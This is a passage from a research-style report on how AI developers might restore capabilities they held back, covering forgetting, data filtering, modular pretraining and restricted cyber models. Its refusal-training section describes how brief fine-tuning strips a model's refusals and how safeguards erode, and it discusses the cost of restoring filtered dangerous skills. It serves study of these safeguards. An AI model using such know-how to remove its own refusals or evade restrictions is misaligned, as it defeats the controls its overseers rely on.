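By this measure, the Qwen2.5 models lost 8.5% of the questions at 3 billion parameters and 6.7% at 32 billion when they were trained to follow instructions, though they gained slightly more than they lost. Models with 32 billion parameters lost between 2.6% and 3.9% after light training in reasoning. The largest loss was 28.8%, in an 8-billion-parameter model trained heavily on mathematics alone. That was more than half of the questions it could answer before. INTELLECT-2 lost only 1.3%, probably because its training had barely changed it.

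The figures overstate how much knowledge the models lost. When the researchers read individual answers, they found coding models that buried the right answer inside a program or gave it as a number when the test required a letter, and the scoring counted these answers as forgotten. Someone who needs a usable answer at once may not care whether the model lost the knowledge or only gave the answer in the wrong form.

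Multiple-choice questions also cover only a small part of what a reserve would need. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of abilities in *CapTrack*. They trained seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical material, then used 28 existing benchmarks to test what the models could do, how they behaved by default and how reliably they carried out instructions. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test but 16.4% lower on multilingual tasks, so a developer that checked only the knowledge test would have missed the loss.

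Instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, did the most harm. Under matched conditions, it lowered scores by an average of 12.7%, compared with 2.7% for preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. An AI defending a network would need to use tools and keep track of a task over several exchanges. Tool use held up fairly well, and the largest average drop for any model family in the legal tests was 7.2%. The ability to keep track of a task declined more, by 16.6% for Llama models and 10.2% for Gemma models.

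Some of the biggest changes were in the models' habits. After instruction fine-tuning on legal material, Gemma models were 54.9% less likely to attempt a task when the request was incomplete. Hurried requests in an emergency may well be incomplete, and the person making them would have trouble telling a model that declines from one that has lost the skill.

The evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Harmon and colleagues found that they usually forget somewhat less, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites earlier work in which forgetting worsened as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

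### Drift, spare capacity and rehearsal

Marek and colleagues offer a possible reason why size alone predicts so little. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can store roughly two to four bits of information per parameter. They suggest that forgetting depends on how much of that space is still free, which depends on training as well as size. They trained two 6-million-parameter models on a mixture of English and Spanish, one on 20 word-pieces per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then trained both further on Spanish alone, with a penalty for drifting from their old predictions. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without losing English, but the heavily trained one was nearly full and could improve its Spanish only by losing some English.

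The penalty is a form of *replay*, which means rehearsing old material while learning new material. The model minimises

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay,

where L_replay measures how far its predictions on old material have moved from those of a frozen copy, and λ sets how much this counts. Developers often no longer have the old data, or cannot share it. Marek and colleagues found that the frozen copy can write a substitute. Given nothing but the marker that opens a document, a model with 1 billion parameters produced scientific abstracts, stories and computer code of the kind found in its original training data. The researchers then taught this model a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores in science and general knowledge, and replay of its own writing removed almost all of the loss. In the 2-million-parameter arithmetic model, replay eliminated forgetting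 entirely.

This looks like an inexpensive way for a restrained incumbent to preserve its model's skills, but it may not preserve the one that matters most. A model's spontaneous writing reflects what is common in its training, so it might contain very little of a rare skill or one the model has learned to refuse to show. Text alone is also not enough to rehearse skills that a model learned by acting, such as searching or using a shop's software. Wang and colleagues point out that rehearsing these skills means keeping the practice environments and scoring systems, which are expensive. A developer that has set aside an ability to break into networks would have to keep a simulated network running and let the model go on attacking it.

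Old versions of the model are a useful alternative. Wang and colleagues had the final model in their sequence attempt tasks from all four stages, while the saved version from the relevant stage graded its answers word by word. Its mathematics score rose from 10.2 to 21.3 and its search score from 33.5 to 45.2, while its online shop score fell by about two points.

Restoring one skill on its own did more damage. When the researchers used the saved search model to repair the version that had just finished shop training, its search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4. They describe the shop skill as largely preserved, but the repaired model's score on the main shop test fell from 34.0 to 15.8. A developer that restores an old skill in a hurry could therefore lose a newer one that it needs just as much. The best overall results came from a method that keeps separate small add-ons for different skills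 and sends each task to the right ones. It scored 21.0 in mathematics, 49.7 in search, 32.9 in the shop and 85.0 in following instructions.

The type of training also affects how far a model drifts. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same improvement on a new task. It also found that forgetting could be predicted from how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

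*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. It also points out that much of the evidence for the rule comes from synthetic tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting under reinforcement learning too, in models that work with both images and text. A developer that updates its models with reinforcement learning probably has less forgetting to worry about, but it still has to check for it.

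### When the skill is hidden rather than erased

When a model fails at a skill it once had, the knowledge often survives. Many people assume the skill is gone, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that new training overwrites the weights that held the old task and destroys the knowledge. If that were always true, a developer would have to teach every forgotten skill again from the beginning.

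Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people so that they would know exactly what it had learned. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then began teaching it about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

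To find out whether the knowledge was still there, they briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original material and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained none of the test answers, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. After this retraining, the model from early in the new training scored nearly 100%, and the model from the end scored 96%. It had lost only a small part of the knowledge and had mostly stopped applying what it knew to questions of that kind, which Zheng and colleagues call *spurious forgetting*. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes such failures to a shallow change in how the model begins its answers, which would explain why they are easy to reverse.

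The test works well for facts because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with another's. It works less well for skills because practicing on half of a set of programming problems does help with the other half, so a good score afterward might come from new learning. An experimenter can control for this by giving the same brief training to a similar model that never had the skill. If the model that once had it does clearly better, some of the skill must have survived.

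In *ACLArena*, the model's search score rose from 14.6 to 33.5 during instruction training, with no further practice in searching. Wang and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the base model on instructions alone, and it reached 26.4 without ever having trained on search. The return of a hidden skill may therefore explain only a small part of the first model's recovery.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out how knowledge can become hidden. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose details, such as home towns, came from separate lists with no entries in common. They then trained it only on new people whose details came from group B's lists. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered although group A never appeared again, and then slowly declined for good.

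Their explanation starts from the fact that a model looks up similar facts in similar ways. In a simplified version of the network, each fact i has a key

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a part that all keys share, eᵢ is specific to the fact, and α sets how much they share. The shared part might reflect the common wording of questions about home towns. At the start, all the new facts push the model toward the same list of answers. This changes the internal representation h of every old fact at a rate of about

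dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old facts move together. They remain distinct from one another, but the shift tips the model's answers toward the new list, and it can no longer read out the old ones.

The network rescales its internal signals to a fixed size, so a large shared shift obscures the details of individual facts. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift begins to interfere with them as well. Further training then reduces the shift, which produces the recovery by making the old facts readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and cause the slow, lasting decline.

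Palit and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo 2, an existing language model with 1 billion parameters. When they taught it about invented people, its recall of old facts fell and then recovered, as expected. When they taught it about real products, its recall of old facts did not recover during training. Most of those facts returned when the researchers removed a single dominant direction from each change in the weights, which shows that the model had still held them. The experiment used only one fairly small model, and the researchers say that recovery is likely to be weaker with real data.

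A bad test result right after an update is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost a skill held in reserve. The slow decline is a bigger concern for a skill that a developer leaves unused through many updates, because each update can do a little lasting damage.

Repair can also be quick. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates a small corrective network for a fine-tuned model without training that model further. They tested it on six models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, each specialised in a subject the system had not seen. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on general tests and kept 99.5% of their specialist performance. The corrective network was about 0.13% of the model's size, too small to hold much of the missing knowledge, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the model. The conditions were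 favourable because the specialist training was a detachable add-on that left the original weights unchanged, and full retraining might leave less to recover.

### Refusal training

Refusal training is the most common way developers hold a capability back, and it mostly hides the capability. Zheng and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter chat model that initially refused every request in a standard set of harmful requests. A very small amount of further training ended the refusals, and an equally small amount restored almost all of them. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, and so little further training probably could not erase everything the model learned from them, or teach it again. More likely, the abilities were there throughout, and a developer that holds the weights can uncover them with brief retraining.

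The test counted whether the model refused, not whether its answers were useful, so it shows that the refusals can be removed quickly but not how skilled the unlocked model would be. Refusals can also hide a decline in skill. If a developer updates a refusing model for two years, each update may erode the unused skill, and ordinary tests will not reveal this because the model refuses to answer. To check whether the skill has declined, the developer has to test a version without the refusals.

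The restrictions that keep a model from using a skill can also weaken. Thede and colleagues found that preference training on legal material unintentionally made Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests. A developer that checks neither the restrictions nor the skill could end up with a model that is less restricted than it intended and less capable than it assumes.

### Long tasks and later generations

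Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than those a frontier developer would hold in reserve. Marek and colleagues mostly used models of up to 46 million parameters and usually added a single new task. The clearest demonstrations of hidden knowledge involve isolated facts. *CapTrack* covers models of up to 80 billion parameters and includes tool use, but it follows each model through only one or two rounds of training. *ACLArena* comes closest to the work a reserve would do. It has four stages in a fixed order, and its hardest task is serving customers in a simulated shop. None of these experiments follows a skill such as multi-day network defense through years of updates.

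It's unclear which way the results would change at that scale. A very large model may have more free capacity, which should reduce forgetting, but it also goes through many more rounds of training.

Long tasks also magnify small losses. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes the job about 90% of the time. If its reliability per step slips to 99%, it finishes only 37% of the time. A test of single steps would show a drop of less than one percentage point, which would count as little or no forgetting in most of these studies.

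A new model can forget a skill only if it was trained from an older model that had it. When a developer pretrains a new generation from scratch, skills that earlier models acquired in post-training do not carry over, so brief retraining cannot recover them from the new weights. The developer must either teach the skills again or use the old model, which still has them but is a generation behind.

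## Experiments on skills that were kept out of training

A developer that pretrains a new model can leave a subject out of the training data. The model then has no forgotten or hidden skill to recover, so the developer would have to teach it the skill for the first time. Data filtering is the cleanest test of this kind of gap because researchers can train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the subject. Comparing the two shows how much ability is missing. Training the filtered model on the omitted material shows how much training its developer would need to add that ability.

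### How much ability goes missing

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They trained one model on unfiltered data and others on data without documents about areas of biology relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On a test in which the models assessed each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the missing subject, and their scores in other fields did not noticeably fall. The original four-option test was a less reliable measure, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%.

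When the researchers trained the filtered models further on unrelated Wikipedia text, the models' knowledge of the missing subject did not change. The same training quickly undid safeguards that suppressed the knowledge in a finished model. A developer therefore can't expect a filtered skill to return as a side effect of unrelated training, as suppressed skills sometimes do.

The filtered models still did well on questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive material out of a model's training and give only trusted users access to a library of it. This would be the fastest way for a restrained incumbent to restore a skill, since it involves no training. But the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the passage, and looking up a fact is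 a much smaller task than defending a network for three days.

A filter can also remove single words and phrases from a document and leave the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Their results in subjects far from medicine held steady.

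To put a number on the gap, Rathi and Radford asked how little training an ordinary model would need to be equally bad at medicine. Let C be the computing power that went into the filtered model, and C_b the amount with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text. The slowdown is

C / C_b.

A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on data with medical content filtered out predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. When the researchers filtered out whole documents rather than smaller pieces of text, the slowdown was about 30 times, partly because many documents about other subjects contain a little medicine.

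Models can also gain part of a missing skill from training on related subjects. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) and 99% as much on other proteins. The filtered models therefore made roughly a third of the improvement on viral proteins without direct training on them, though the interval is wide.

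### What it costs to put the ability back

The 7,000 figure measures how much less efficiently a model learns medicine when it trains only on text about other subjects. It does not measure how much training would restore the skill, because the model learns directly from medical text, and much faster, once that text returns. Similarly, someone learning French from stray phrases in English novels might need thousands of times as long as a student with a textbook, but if they then bought the textbook, the course would not take them thousands of times longer than usual.

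Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could train filtered material back in fairly efficiently, because filtering has most of its effect early in training. Starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. This is indirect evidence that the material could be restored efficiently, because those models were trained on the medical text early on, whereas a developer restoring it would add it at the end.

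To measure how much compute it takes to undo the filtering, Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered models on the missing viral proteins until each performed as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Retraining the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). They estimated the cost at $47 to $79 on a single high-end chip. The range is wide because they checked this model at only four points during the retraining.

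These sums are easier to judge as a share of the original training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model read about 315 billion tokens, so pretraining took roughly

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (315 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations,

or about 5,700 exaFLOPs. Restoration therefore cost between

14 / 5,700 ≈ 0.25% and 24 / 5,700 ≈ 0.4%

of the pretraining compute. At the same chip prices, the pretraining would have cost about $19,000. There was also a small side effect. In the 650-million-parameter model, restoring the viral skill made predictions for other proteins slightly worse, but the loss was more than ten times smaller than the gain.

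The biology models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is only 0.055% of the models' original training data. Maiwald and colleagues treat it as roughly the amount needed for full recovery and estimate that one such run would cost about $50. However, the *Deep Ignorance* runs ended there, so the $50 estimate may reflect the length of the test more than the cost of full recovery. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms.

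*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports a much higher estimate. Restoring a filtered subject to a 7-billion-parameter model took up to 13% as many tokens as were used to train it, more than 200 times the share in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies differ in subject, in how thoroughly they filtered and in what they count as restored, so no single percentage is safe to plan with.

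This difference can determine whether a developer restores a skill in time. Suppose a company spent 90 days pretraining a model and can use all the same chips to restore the skill. Training with 0.4% of the original compute would take about nine hours. Training with 13% would take nearly 12 days, which is too long if the company has only ten days to respond to a threat. Neither figure includes the time needed to prepare the data, test the result or get permission to use it.

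The amount of training a model needs to gain a skill also depends on whether it ever had that skill. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, models that had never trained on chess needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned chess and then had it removed. If relearning took one day, learning from scratch would take 5 to 20 days at the same training speed. Two models could therefore do equally badly on a chess test and still differ this much in how long they would take to learn the game.

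Rathi and Radford found a similar difference, which was larger when the filter was more thorough. They compared filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then gone through *unlearning*, further training meant to remove a subject from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the model trained without medical words and phrases took 13 times as many tokens as restoring the unlearned model. When the filter had removed whole documents instead, restoration took only 1.5 times as many. Knowing that a developer "filtered out" a skill is therefore not enough to estimate how long it would need to restore it.

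### The right data must exist

All these prices apply only if the missing material is ready to use. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing it, which is reasonable for viral proteins because most of the sequences are in public databases. For other subjects, the data could cost far more than the computing. The biology texts that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests, several thousand times the estimated price of a training run.

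A developer that filters its own data has already identified what the model is missing. If it keeps the removed documents, it has most of what it needs to teach the subject later. Otherwise, it may have to collect and sort the material again during the emergency. Storing the most sensitive material in one place does carry some risk. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

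Stored documents also help only with what people have already written down. They could teach a model how known attacks on computer networks work, but a new kind of rogue AI might behave in ways that nobody has described. And a filter does not collect the practice environments a model needs for skills it learns by acting.

### Whether the relative price rises with model size

Frontier models are far larger than any of the models tested, so it matters how the amount of retraining needed changes with size, and the studies disagree on this. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining compute, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

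At least part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams trained their models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, as developers usually do, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Because of this difference, the same increase in the compute needed to restore a skill can be a falling or a rising share of pretraining compute. For example, suppose that doubling a model's size triples the compute needed for restoration. If the larger model is also trained on twice as much text, its pretraining takes four times as much compute, and the share falls by a quarter. If it is trained on the same amount of text, its pretraining takes only twice as much compute, and the share rises by half.

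The protein results are also less clear at the top of the range than the general trend suggests. Using the same rule of thumb for pretraining, the shares work out as follows:

| Model size (parameters) | Restoration (exaFLOPs) | Pretraining (exaFLOPs) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | about 280 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | about 1,230 | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | about 5,670 | 0.25–0.42% |

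The share more than doubles between the first two sizes, but the ranges for the larger two overlap, so it may have stopped rising. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, which makes small differences hard to trust. The absolute penalty clearly rose with size, and they suggest it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

A model's size may matter less to a developer than its general ability. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* found that a model needed less data to acquire a missing skill as it progressed. This supports a version of the overhang argument, in which a company that leaves one skill out while improving its models in other ways may later be able to add that skill with less data. But the benefit has a limit, since the paper also cites earlier findings that very long pretraining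 can leave a model worse after a fixed amount of fine-tuning.

### Building one model with the skill and one without

Developers filter data partly so that thieves and misusers cannot easily restore a dangerous skill, but a reserve works only if its owner can restore the skill quickly. *DETER* (2026) tested a technique that actively suppresses a subject during pretraining instead of just leaving it out. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, reversing the suppression took about 20 times as much further training as reversing ordinary filtering. A company that chose this technique for security would also need that extra training if it had to restore the skill by the same method as a thief.

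One way out is to put the skill in a part of the model that only the owner has. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, divided the main processing blocks of a transformer into a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. If h_in is the signal entering such a block, the signal leaving it is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

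where E₁ is the core, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a text about virology, the virology module is on and always learns from it, while the core learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. Switching the module off leaves a model that resembles one trained on filtered data.

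The researchers tested an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module off, the model closely matched one trained without that subject. Turning the module back on restored the skill to an ordinary model's level without changing the rest of the model's performance. Several modules could run together without interfering with one another. One training run replaced five (one for a basic model and one for each subject) and used about a fifth of the compute.

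The design also worked well when the data was imperfectly labelled, which is important because no developer can label all its data correctly. When half the training texts had no labels, filtering let through so much unwanted knowledge that the filtered models were as good at the excluded subjects as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular one. Even 60% is a lot of leftover ability, far more than the one seven-thousandth that Rathi and Radford reached with medicine. Roland and colleagues think that small models owe most of their performance on any subject to general language skills, and found that the gap widened as models grew to 5 billion parameters.

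For a restrained incumbent, such a module would make the skill latent by design. The developer could restore the skill in the model itself by switching the module on. But it would have to train the dangerous skill in advance, which some forms of restraint rule out, and anyone who stole the complete weights would get the module as well. Nobody knows yet whether the separation would survive frontier scale or the post-training that turns a base model into a working assistant. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, not whether they could carry out tasks. Network attack and defense overlap a great deal, and the researchers warn that a clean split may be impossible where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

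### Eliciting an ability or creating one

Filtering experiments deal mainly with knowledge that models absorb from text. An AI that acts over many steps usually gets much of its skill from reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only brings out existing ones. If a model lacks an ability entirely, the training may have nothing to reward.

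*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* explains the difference with a formula. Let p₀(y) be the chance that the original model gives answer y, and R(y) the reward for that answer. Many forms of reinforcement learning also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of such training is a model that gives answer y with a probability proportional to

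p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. A good answer that starts out 10,000 times rarer than a bad one becomes the more likely of the two once the difference in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is about 9.2. This can look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared, although the good answer was possible all along. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

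Language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so a true zero is rare. What matters in practice is whether the behaviour turns up in the number of tries the developer can afford. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model shows a behaviour in 1 of every 1,000 tries on average, a developer that makes 64 tries has about a 6% chance of seeing it, but one that makes 5,000 is almost certain to. The boundary between eliciting an ability and creating it therefore depends on the number of tries. It also depends on the tools, because a model that can search or run programs can reach answers it would never have produced unaided.

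The evidence for elicitation comes mostly from tests that give the original model more tries. Qu cites work by Yue and colleagues in which models did much better on the first try after reinforcement learning, but the original models often caught up when given enough tries. Qu also cites opposing evidence from Yuan and colleagues, who taught models two operations separately and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to combine the two.

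*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) reports a case in which training may have created a new capability in competition mathematics. During reinforcement learning, Deng showed a 7-billion-parameter model each problem together with a smaller model's wrong attempt at a different problem. Out of 60 later test problems, the trained model solved 13 that the original model had never solved in thousands of tries, and failed on only two that the original had solved. The trained model therefore seems to have reached solutions that were practically out of reach before.

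This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 2,048 random guesses would include the right one about 87% of the time, and a single correct answer among thousands of attempts proves little about ability. Deng also trained only two models for this comparison, and on an earlier year's problems the trained model lost four and gained three. The result is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can only sharpen existing skills, but it doesn't justify a developer counting on it to create a missing skill quickly.

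### Having every part of a skill but not the whole

A restrained developer is most likely to have a model that can do each part of a job but has never done the whole job. In November 2026, Qu tested this situation with two operations on five-digit numbers. One moves the first digit to the end. The other adds three to the first digit, with 7 wrapping round to 0, 8 to 1 and 9 to 2. Each problem was a chain of two to four operations that included both kinds. For example, moving the first digit of 41827 to the end gives 18274, and adding three to the new first digit gives 48274.

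Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly but saw no mixed chains. On 150 new problems, with 64 tries at each, none of them produced a single correct chain. Qu then gave them reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct solutions. In a second and third version of the experiment, the models first studied 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed chains. The table gives the share of single tries that succeeded before and after reinforcement learning:

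| Model | No examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Without examples, both Qwen models learned nothing, although they had mastered every component. They never produced a full solution, so the training had no success to reinforce. With 100 examples, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then made those successes more frequent. When Qu repeated the experiment with models that had never learned the second operation separately, 100 examples had no effect. With 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from under 1% to between 17% and 40%.

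Qu found the explanation for Gemma's apparent exception to the rule in the training records. The model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, and these rare successes were enough to start the learning. Testing had not revealed them, with nearly 10,000 failed tries on the test problems. So a developer whose model fails every test can't conclude that reinforcement learning will fail too. The developer has to look for successes on the training problems.

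The puzzle with the key and the chest showed that a rare behaviour takes more training to bring out. Qu's experiment also showed that good scores on the separate parts are a poor guide to how rare the whole will be. The problem gets much worse as tasks get longer. If a defensive operation has 20 steps, and the model does each one correctly and independently with probability s, the whole attempt succeeds with probability s²⁰. At 90% per step, that is about 12%, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to reinforce. At 70%, it is about 1 in 1,250. At 50%, it is about one in a million, so the developer would hardly ever see a success, even though the model passes each component test half the time.

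The same arithmetic suggests one reason why general progress might make missing skills easier to train. If better general training raises the success rate on each step from 70% to 90%, the model completes the whole task about 150 times as often, even without practicing it. A developer that leaves out one skill but keeps improving its models may therefore find that the skill has become practical to train, but one that has paused all work does not get this benefit.

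Qu proposes a way to find out where a model stands before anyone trains it. The tester gives it the first t steps of a correct solution and records how often it completes the rest. If H(t) is that success rate, and H(0) is the rate without help, the gap is

G(t) = H(t) − H(0).

A large gap suggests that the model can do the later steps but has trouble putting the whole task together. Worked examples, help with planning or rewards for partial progress may then be enough. If the model still fails with help, it may lack some of the components, and the developer has to teach those first. Qu cautions that the result depends on how the tester divides the task. In one case the division was misleading, because models that had learned the second operation only inside chains could use it there but failed when asked to do it alone.

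Such a test and teaching by example both need at least one correct solution. For Qu's puzzles, a computer could generate as many as needed. For a three-day defence of a network, an example is a record of people or machines doing it successfully, in a real network or a realistic copy. A developer that has never allowed its models to do this work may have no such records, and producing a few hundred could take longer than the training.

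## The 2026 record of AI models held back from general use

Cybersecurity is the only field where developers have held back a strong capability and then deployed it under limits. The record covers less than a year, but it involves customers, governments and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

### Restricted models from April to October

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). It had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

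Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic reported in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

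In February OpenAI had already begun a broader programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which automatically checks the identity of people who work in security and relaxes some of the limits on what its models will do for them. It later added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for extra cyber skill. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. In May OpenAI announced a limited preview of a successor in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

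Glasswing initially limited access to a short list of invited organisations, while OpenAI let people apply and prepared a special version of the model for them in advance. If an emergency had come in May, OpenAI would have had more people who already knew how to use its restricted models, but also more accounts to watch for misuse.

In June Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was for the public, and when its filters flagged a request about cyberattacks, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This is a clear case of latent capability, because the public model's strongest cyber skills were present but blocked.

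Later that month both versions went offline, including Mythos 5, the more capable version meant for restricted use. The Verge's *Anthropic releases Opus 5 with ‘close’ to Fable 5’s capabilities* reports that Fable 5 had angered the US government and that the models came back with stronger cyber safeguards after weeks of negotiations.

The shutdown is the closest thing in the record to a test of how long it takes to bring back a finished model, and it took a few weeks. Nothing suggests that the model had lost any skill. Negotiation, and perhaps building the new safeguards, took up the time. In an emergency a government might agree within hours, but it might also want the model kept off, so a developer that plans to lift its own limits cannot assume that it will get to decide.

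In August OpenAI paused some of its work on its Astra model, a deeper form of restraint than a filter.

By October Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach. It expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which reduces filtering for approved security professionals, into three tiers that security teams can apply for. The tiers include access to Anthropic's most capable models, and existing Glasswing members move into one of them.

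### Models with less cyber training

Anthropic also tried to limit a model's cyber skills during training without limiting its other skills. It "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April as the first model on which it would try out new safeguards. It did not describe the method.

Opus 4.7's scores suggest that the training had some effect. On the CyberGym benchmark, a model must reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real software from descriptions of them. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, slightly below the 73.8% of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. *Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end* (2026) points out that Opus 4.7's score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, rose by 10.9 points over Opus 4.6's. Programming and cyber skill usually improve together, so one would expect the cyber score to have risen too.

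But CyberGym is only one benchmark, and the models may have been close to its ceiling. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats it as essentially saturated, though there was still some room for higher scores, since Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what Opus 4.7 would have scored without the intervention.

Anthropic did not train the next two models in the series, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes this as intentional and adds that Opus 5 became much better at these tasks anyway, because it had become more capable in general. Opus 5, released in July, is therefore the nearest real case of a frontier developer leaving a skill unreinforced.

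Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8 and with the restricted Mythos 5, with the safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
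| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

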